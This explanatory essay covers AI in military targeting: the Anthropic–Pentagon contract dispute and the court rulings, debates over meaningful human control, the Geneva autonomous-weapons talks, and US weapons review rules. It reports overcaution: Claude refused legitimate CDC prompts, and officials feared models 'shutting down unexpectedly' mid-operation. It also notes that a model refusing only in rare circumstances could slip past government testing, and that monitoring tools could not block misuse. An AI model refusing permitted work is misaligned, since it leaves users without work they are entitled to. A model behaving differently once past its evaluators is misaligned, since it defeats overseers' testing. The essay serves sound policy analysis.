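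Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the tool cannot block anything. Terms like these restrain a customer that intends to comply, because its lawyers will tell staff what the contract forbids, but they cannot stop a customer from breaking them in secret. If the company whose software ranked the drilling rig had required an analyst to open a second image before any attack, it could not have known that analysts on a classified network were skipping this step unless somebody told it.

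A trained refusal needs no access to the network because it is part of the model that the army installs. But a model has only the text and images it is given, which often do not reveal the purpose of a request. An instruction to sort vehicles by length could come from a traffic office or a targeting cell. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but there may be no time to do that in a battle.

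Updates give Anthropic less power over Claude Gov than a developer has over a phone app. A deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic could decline to supply the replacement or end its contract, but neither step would disable the copy already deployed. The Pentagon also wants to depend less on its suppliers for changes, and *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) describes its efforts to obtain the rights to modify AI systems with or without the contractor's participation.

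### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two exclusions

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a provision allowing "any lawful use". The Pentagon had already demanded this of Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, when they began discussing a wider deployment of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

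The exclusions left room for much military work. Anthropic permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It also permitted weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An exclusion for autonomous warfare does not obviously cover decision support either. Under these terms, Claude could probably have proposed the truck as a target, as long as an officer decided whether to attack it.

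Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exclusion. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He told the Pentagon more than once that Anthropic would help it switch to another supplier if it preferred.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, thought the exclusions endangered operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic submitted in court identify the operation as the capture of the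 Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin noted that Michael could not point to any step Anthropic had taken to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in two courts six days later.

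### What the other companies signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The wording it published lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause adds no restriction beyond those existing rules, so the Pentagon could weaken it by changing its policy, unless the contract fixes the policy as it stood at signing. OpenAI later added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

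OpenAI placed more weight on how it would deliver the model. It said it would run the system in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep its own security-cleared staff involved, which would give it more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Amodei dismissed the filters as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. Filters have the same difficulty as trained refusals, because both depend on inferring a request's purpose from the request itself. Running the model in the cloud does at least let the supplier switch it off.

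The other two agreements are known mainly from press reports. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February. Google, whose staff had objected eight years earlier to software that only labelled objects in video, followed in April with an agreement that allows any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the parties do not intend the system for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If the reports are accurate, Google would struggle to enforce the stated intention.

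### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Hegseth used the phrase "supply chain risk" in both designations, but the two statutes he relied on define it differently. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions refer to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

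Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this description. In a four-page memorandum, the government's only written rationale, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By August the government had largely abandoned this claim, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, but it still said it could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's conduct. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security, and the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

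Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum is strong evidence of this. It says the risk rose when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, but a company's statements to newspapers reveal little about whether it will tamper with its software. Lin also gave weight to the punishment coming the day after Amodei's public refusal. That is weaker evidence, because Hegseth had set the date on 24 February, before Amodei published the statement. Her stronger point about timing is that the record does not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers, although the restrictions had been in force for two years and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance in the meantime.

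Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing before penalising it. Mondaq reports that the government conceded Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all business with the company. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and wrote that it was free to choose any supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

The definition in the second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, does not use the word "adversary". It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its function. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority.

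Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must refer to something underhand, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas replied that the word does not always imply a bad motive, and that Anthropic deliberately shapes how Claude functions by training it to refuse certain tasks. He saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

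The majority also thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

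The danger therefore lies in the next version of the model, not the one already installed. The Pentagon tests each version and would probably notice a model that refused often and openly, but it could miss one that refused only in rare circumstances. The past refusals are weaker evidence. Lin describes only one, at the public health agency, which involved the commercial version, and Anthropic said that government customers had otherwise given only positive feedback on Claude.

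Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it to cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* extends the point to ordinary software companies, which can cut off customers who do not pay and could therefore "deny" the government a service.

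The statute offers some protection against this, because the secretary must find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth exclude Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have taken time and money. If saving that effort is reason enough, the second requirement will rarely protect a supplier whose product the military uses widely.

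The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes differ, and the appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the statute in her case. The courts disagree much more about motive. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Part of the difference is that Lin was also reviewing Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which went far beyond any contract term and were not under review in the appeals court. But she also found retaliation in a designation that Hegseth signed on the same day as the one the appeals court upheld.

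The majority's reasoning resembles Teller's argument that making a weapon does not give anyone the right to decide how it is used. However, Teller was free to stop work without the government calling him a security risk.

For now the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, though other agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.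 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Elected officials and suppliers

Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but they can't remove the head of a software company. That is the best reason for leaving decisions about war to elected officials, and those officials need tools that work when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty grows with the number of suppliers. If a targeting network contains models from five companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, an officer with four minutes to act against a missile launcher may not know which request will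 fail and would have no time to call a company for permission.

Anthropic trained Claude and knows more than the Pentagon about how it goes wrong. An aircraft maker can state a plane's maximum load without interfering in the air force's command. But an air force may decide in an emergency to overload the plane and accept the risk, and Anthropic's terms would not have let the Pentagon make the equivalent choice. Knowing a product's limits therefore justifies a warning more easily than a prohibition. To justify the prohibition, Anthropic must also claim that it may decline to take part in something it considers wrong. It did so when it said that dropping the restrictions would contradict its deeply held values. If those who supply the means to kill share responsibility for foreseeable deaths, as argued in the previous section, they must be allowed to refuse.

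These positions conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. A limit that a company states before the sale leaves officials free to buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. A company that could halt an operation already under way would hold a veto, but Anthropic lacked the technical means to do that, and Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions. If Michael reported it correctly, the suggestion that officers should ask the company for exceptions was a mistake, because it would have drawn the company into individual decisions. The government's argument would also be stronger if only one company could supply something the country urgently needed, because that company's refusal would then determine whether the country could get it.

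The Pentagon had a sound reason to keep a model that might refuse orders out of its weapons, including those built by contractors. It could have pursued that aim by ending its own contract with Anthropic and specifying in later contracts which systems must not contain Claude. The majority thought an ordinary termination on the same security grounds would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. Even if that is right, the designation also affects Anthropic's contracts with other companies, and Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures together could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The appeals court doubted that the company had suffered much, given its reported valuation of over $900 billion. A small supplier with similar doubts about its product could not absorb such a loss and might keep quiet, and the military would then not hear about the product's faults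 from the people who know it best.

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its own limits and relies on those in law and Pentagon policy. For autonomous weapons, the policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean that a person must approve each attack.

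## Setting a standard for human control

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open what a person has to do before a weapon kills someone. That depends on the reason for involving a person. Opponents of autonomous weapons usually say that people will make fewer terrible mistakes than machines, that a human decision shows respect for the person attacked, and that somebody has to answer for the death. These reasons call for different standards, and a well-known defence of autonomous weapons weakens some of them more than others.

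### Arkin's case for machines

Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told the American broadcaster NPR that machines do not understand a situation as people do, so the risk of misidentifying a target is very high (quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). For example, a human observer might notice that the men around a long truck are lowering pipe into the ground, but software that has learned only the outline of a launcher would miss this and could mistake the truck for one.

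The argument from respect applies even if the weapon makes no mistakes. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power of life and death over people. A soldier about to fire can at least see the target as a human being and hold back, but a weapon that fires because a sensor reading matched a profile gives the target no such chance.

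The argument about who is responsible for deaths came up repeatedly in Geneva. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, Panama's delegate argued that without human control, nobody could determine who was legally responsible for a war crime.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, replied to such critics in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and in later papers. He wanted people to compare machines with real soldiers, not ideal ones. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, and only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Arkin argued that a robot can hold fire until the target's identity is certain, because it has no life to protect, and that it feels no rage when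 a comrade dies. He also argued that it would not explain away evidence that contradicts what it expects, as he thought the crew of the USS Vincennes had done in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each attack against the rules of war and block the unlawful ones. He did not think such machines existed yet, and he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they did.

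If Arkin is right about future machines, the argument from mistakes will eventually weaken, but it will keep some force. A cruel or frightened soldier endangers the people near one patrol, while a software fault is present in every copy, so every drone with the same training would make the same mistake about every drilling rig. Arkin's evidence also supports a different arrangement at least as well, in which soldiers and the ethical governor could each veto the other's use of force. This would stop many of the crimes in the survey without removing anyone's judgement.

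The argument from respect supports a rule against autonomous weapons that target people much better than a rule against all autonomous weapons, since it does not apply to a gun that shoots at missiles. Human soldiers also kill without seeing their victims' faces, as when an artillery crew shells a position ten kilometres away. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, conceded in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the strongest version of the argument treats the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which soldiers kill, then what counts as disrespect is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow still thought this enough to justify a ban, and conventions do matter in war. Armies punish soldiers for mutilating the dead, for example.

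The strongest remaining reason for human control is that someone must answer for wrongful deaths. Even if machines halved the number of these deaths, people could still ask why the other victims died. Arkin could rightly reply that the commander who sent the machine must answer, but commanders can give reasons for a strike only if they understood beforehand what the weapon was likely to do in that place. Accountability therefore requires a person with that knowledge and the power to act on it, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

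### Tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that control would consist of. It called for meaningful human control over each attack. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that pressing a button when a computer prompts it is not enough. They asked for predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, the chance to act in time, and accountability.

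These are all good things, but the list does not explain why together they amount to control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an explanation in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when the actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to a whole system of people, software and procedures, and arrived at two conditions for control.

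**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Evaluators can check this by changing a morally relevant fact and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes with it.

**Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Similarly, people blame a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash, because the driver decided to drink before driving.

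A destroyer alone on the open sea with its Phalanx gun switched on can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions, even though nobody approves each shot. The captain wants to protect the crew without hitting airliners or friendly jets. The gun fires only at objects that approach the ship at the speed and on the path of a missile, so it does not fire at an airliner high overhead. When friendly jets are due to pass low over the ship, the captain orders that the gun not fire. The system meets the tracking condition because the captain and the gun together respond to the facts that matter. It meets the tracing condition because the captain has seen in exercises what sets the gun off and knows who will face questions if it hits the wrong aircraft. But if headquarters forgets to tell the captain about the jets, the system fails to track an important reason not to fire.

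In the case of the drilling rig, someone did approve the attack. Suppose that the software scored the rig at 0.94 and the officer had half a minute and one cropped image. The most important fact was that the truck belonged to a drilling crew. This did not lower the score, because the training pictures contained hardly any rigs, and it did not influence the officer, who could not see the drill. A launcher and a rig would have led to the same strike, so tracking fails. Tracing also fails if nobody knew both that the training pictures lacked rigs and that the officer would have only half a minute. The engineer knew only the first, the officer knew only the second, and the commander who set up the procedure never asked about either. If a second image showing the drill was one click away, the officer could have found out what the truck was, and it is arguable whether tracing fails.

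"In a position to understand" is the part of the account most open to interpretation. An army could claim that an officer met this standard because the officer was free to read a 400-page test report. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify that a weapon must respond to moral reasons, because a weapon that carries out a massacre as ordered is also responding to its commander's reasons. People then have to agree on what the moral reasons are, though in targeting the law of war supplies much of the answer. A robot with a working ethical governor could satisfy the tracking condition, so the two conditions do not rule out the machine that Arkin had in mind, but they do require somebody to understand it well enough to answer for what it does.

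### The Red Cross's limits

Officers cannot run a philosophical test before each launch, but they could write the limits proposed by the Red Cross into an order. In 2021 the Red Cross called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the type of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, such as only where no civilians are present. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

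The limit on targets in ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is stricter than existing law. It would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a missile truck but not the shed sheltering it, because the shed is a target only because of how it is used.

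The Red Cross opposes autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of the difficulty of distinguishing those who may be attacked from those who may not. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

A limit on targets does not stop a weapon from mistaking a rig for a launcher, but limits on area and time make such mistakes rarer. Suppose that two civilian lorries resembling a launcher pass through every ten square kilometres of a region each day, and that the software mistakes one in a hundred of them for a launcher. A weapon that searches ten square kilometres for an hour would meet a lookalike about once in twelve missions and attack one about once in 1,200. If the same weapon searched 400 square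 kilometres for a whole day, it would meet about 80 lookalikes and, with enough munitions, make nearly one wrongful attack per mission on average. The software's error rate is the same in both cases, and only the area and time set by the officer differ. A limit on the number of attacks would also cap the damage, and the Red Cross, Ireland, Egypt and Portugal all asked the Geneva experts to restore such a limit to their draft.

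According to the United Nations transcript, the Red Cross told the experts that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. The draft it was defending gave no figures for its limits on area and time, so an officer who ordered a search of 400 square kilometres would still have set a limit.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

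The United States objects to the word "control" as well as to "meaningful". In a 2018 working paper, it argued that an operator who approves a weapon's suggestions by reflex may have plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgement. A commander can also exercise judgement but have little control, for example by thinking carefully about a target and then launching a missile that nobody can recall.

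The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) identifies three arguments in American statements in Geneva: that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions; that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them; and that people remain accountable whatever the weapon does. The United States also holds that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the mission, so a gun that defends a base against drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

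Flexibility is needed because, as Singapore's delegate pointed out, air defences may have only seconds to react, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. But this is an objection to constant supervision, which the main proposals did not demand. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, points out that the draft before the experts in late August explicitly did not require "constant direct human control". The destroyer's gun would satisfy both the Red Cross's limits and the American standard.

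A better objection is that "meaningful human control" means different things to different states, which makes it a poor basis for a binding rule. The same is true of "appropriate". If an officer has 29 seconds for each target, a campaigner can call the control meaningless while a general calls the judgement appropriate for a fast-moving war, and neither phrase gives a way to settle the disagreement. The American phrase also lets the force using the weapon decide what is appropriate. The Lieber Institute warns that without firmer safeguards, such as minimum review procedures, the standard may become a formality.

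A law can work even if its wording is vague. The ban on "excessive" harm to civilians is vague, but courts can compare a decision with what a reasonable commander would have decided. Judgements about human control have no comparable tradition, so they need facts that an outsider can check. The details that diplomats attach to a phrase about human control therefore matter more than which phrase they choose. For example, a mission order shows how large an area a weapon may search and for how long. An inspector could also show the software 200 pictures of drilling rigs and count how many it labels as launchers. If it mislabels 60, it should not be choosing targets where people drill for water.

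### How the wording changed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026 their expert group drafted "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding.

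GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It asked states to ensure that a human assessed the legal obligations, especially the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and gave due regard to ethics. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the summer of 2026 the proposed measures included limits on targets, time, space and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission, and people would have to be able to deactivate it.

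In the last week of talks, which began on 31 August, the chair reordered the phrase to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer described both words. Control could then include things that are not human, such as a timer that shuts the weapon down. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase suggested that someone had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of how a state controls its forces. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The text also allowed them to do so "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh worried that this would reduce human involvement to a procedure carried out far from the attack. That worry seems more serious than the word order, since a timer is a good form of control if the person who set it knew what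 the weapon would encounter before it shut down.

The chair also deleted a paragraph from the December draft under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. Some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty language. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair told them that "should" might weaken existing duties. He left the matter to future negotiations.

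The largest cuts were made on the last day, behind closed doors. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States especially for weakening the text. The final version does not mention the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four are close to what an inspector would need to apply the two philosophical conditions. Someone who cannot predict what a weapon will respond to cannot show that it tracks the right reasons, and without a record of how it selected a target, it is harder to find the person who should have known better. Without the references to design, the text also contains little about the duties of those who build the weapons.

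The Washington Post, as summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, reported that the two delegations also removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The December draft has no clause that plainly requires a person to check each target. The closest clause requires a human to make a legal assessment, which a commander could do before launch without seeing any target. If the Post meant a later version of this clause, the removed requirement was weaker than a check on every target, but it was still the clearest statement that a person must make the legal assessment.

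The final text keeps a description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law of war, and the principle that compliance requires control and human judgement. States disagree about how much else it keeps. At a preparatory meeting a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy said that the report contained concrete measures to put human judgement and control into practice. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply them. France said that the subjects still missing included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Turkey had already stated on the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, that it did not read the text as creating any legal standard beyond existing law.

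### Three positions on a treaty

At the same preparatory meeting, Russia said human control was important for compliance with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. If each state set its own terms, it could call almost any arrangement human control, and no other state would have grounds to object.

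The American delegate praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on control and human judgement, and asked for several more years of expert work, with more meetings and special subgroups. A working paper of 4 November made a more definite proposal. According to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report, it called for five more years of talks on a non-binding instrument, which states could adopt and update faster than a treaty. The paper also makes a version of Arkin's argument that weapons with well-chosen autonomous functions can endanger civilians less than weapons without them. That may well be true of some weapons, but it is a poor reason to reject limits on area and duration, which a precise weapon could easily meet.

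Austria told the meeting that the September text was well below its expectations, after a few delegations made fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to negotiate a protocol based on that text, because it thought more discussion would not settle what the experts had left open. South Africa also asked for a clear negotiating mandate, but warned against moving the talks elsewhere and dividing the states. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments.

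Support for negotiations had grown quickly. During one week in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. The resolution is not binding, and voting for "an instrument" commits a state to less than demanding a treaty does, which may explain the much higher figure.

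### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end, a demand that no other state supported. *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (Moise, 2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the conference's Swiss president proposed two years of negotiations towards a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within one year.

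Accounts conflict on where the larger European states stood. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, based on a Guardian report, places Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding rules, while Moise reports that they supported negotiations and left the legal form open. Moise's account fits better with what France had said in September, that it was willing to accept a mandate to negotiate but also to work on one that everyone could support.

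The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop, by consensus, an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept.

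The experts now have to develop an instrument, not just its elements as under the previous mandate. But any state can still block a limit on area, time or targets, as happened in September. A majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and Panama has suggested exploring that route, but the conference would also need consensus to adopt one.

States could instead negotiate outside the convention, in the General Assembly or among willing states. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, after talks under the convention had produced only partial restrictions. Russia and the United States never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. The treaty's supporters would have to choose between strict rules without the largest military powers and weaker rules those powers might accept. In the meantime, each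 state judges for itself whether a new weapon leaves people enough control, mainly in the legal review it conducts before fielding the weapon.

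## Reviewing and testing a system before it is fielded

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds more than 170 states, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The Pentagon has nevertheless reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges states outside the Protocol to conduct such reviews.

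A reviewer begins with the treaties that ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. If none applies, the reviewer asks whether the weapon would injure soldiers more than any military purpose requires, whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. These questions concern the weapon's normal use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could use it to commit murder.

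The reviewer of a rifle can leave it to the soldier to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. An autonomous weapon does part of that work itself, so its reviewer needs to know how often it mistakes a drilling rig for a missile launcher, and how many drilling rigs there are where the army will use it. The reviewer may well find the weapon lawful over open sea, for example, but not in a valley full of lorries, and commanders then have to respect that condition.

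No outside body checks these reviews. States do not have to publish them, and most have never disclosed whether they carry them out. A state that buys a weapon abroad must review it too, which is difficult if the seller does not share the training data and test results.

### The American procedure

The United States adds a policy review to the legal one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012 and covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, whose office revised the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

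The directive sets out how to obtain approval for autonomous weapons and requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard that the United States defended in Geneva. It does not require an operator in the loop, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as claiming in June 2026 that, under the directive, there has always been one.

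The first step is to establish whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials at all. Four kinds do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, and fire only at equipment;
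- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Phalanx gun fits the second exemption, but a drone that hunts missile trucks by itself fits none. A drone like the Altius, which has an autonomous mode but can also work without it, is exempt from senior review only if nobody intends to use that mode, so the exemption depends on stated intention as well as on what the drone can do. Commanders need specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

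A weapon that is not exempt needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design allows for human judgement and that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to everything else nearby. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends, or stop or request the operator's input. The officials also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

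A weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the under secretary for research. This approval requires more than plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training and controls they can understand. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the data that could make the weapon fail, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

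The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires unintended attacks to be kept to "acceptable levels" and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which an army could reach by never firing. That is reasonable, but it means two groups of officials could both comply even if one accepted a mistake in every hundred encounters and the other accepted only one in ten thousand.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. As worded, the waiver leaves the ordinary testing rules and the legal review in force, but senior officials would no longer check whether they had been followed. The Pentagon must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons in unclassified form (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). It must also send Congress yearly reports on approvals until the end of 2029.

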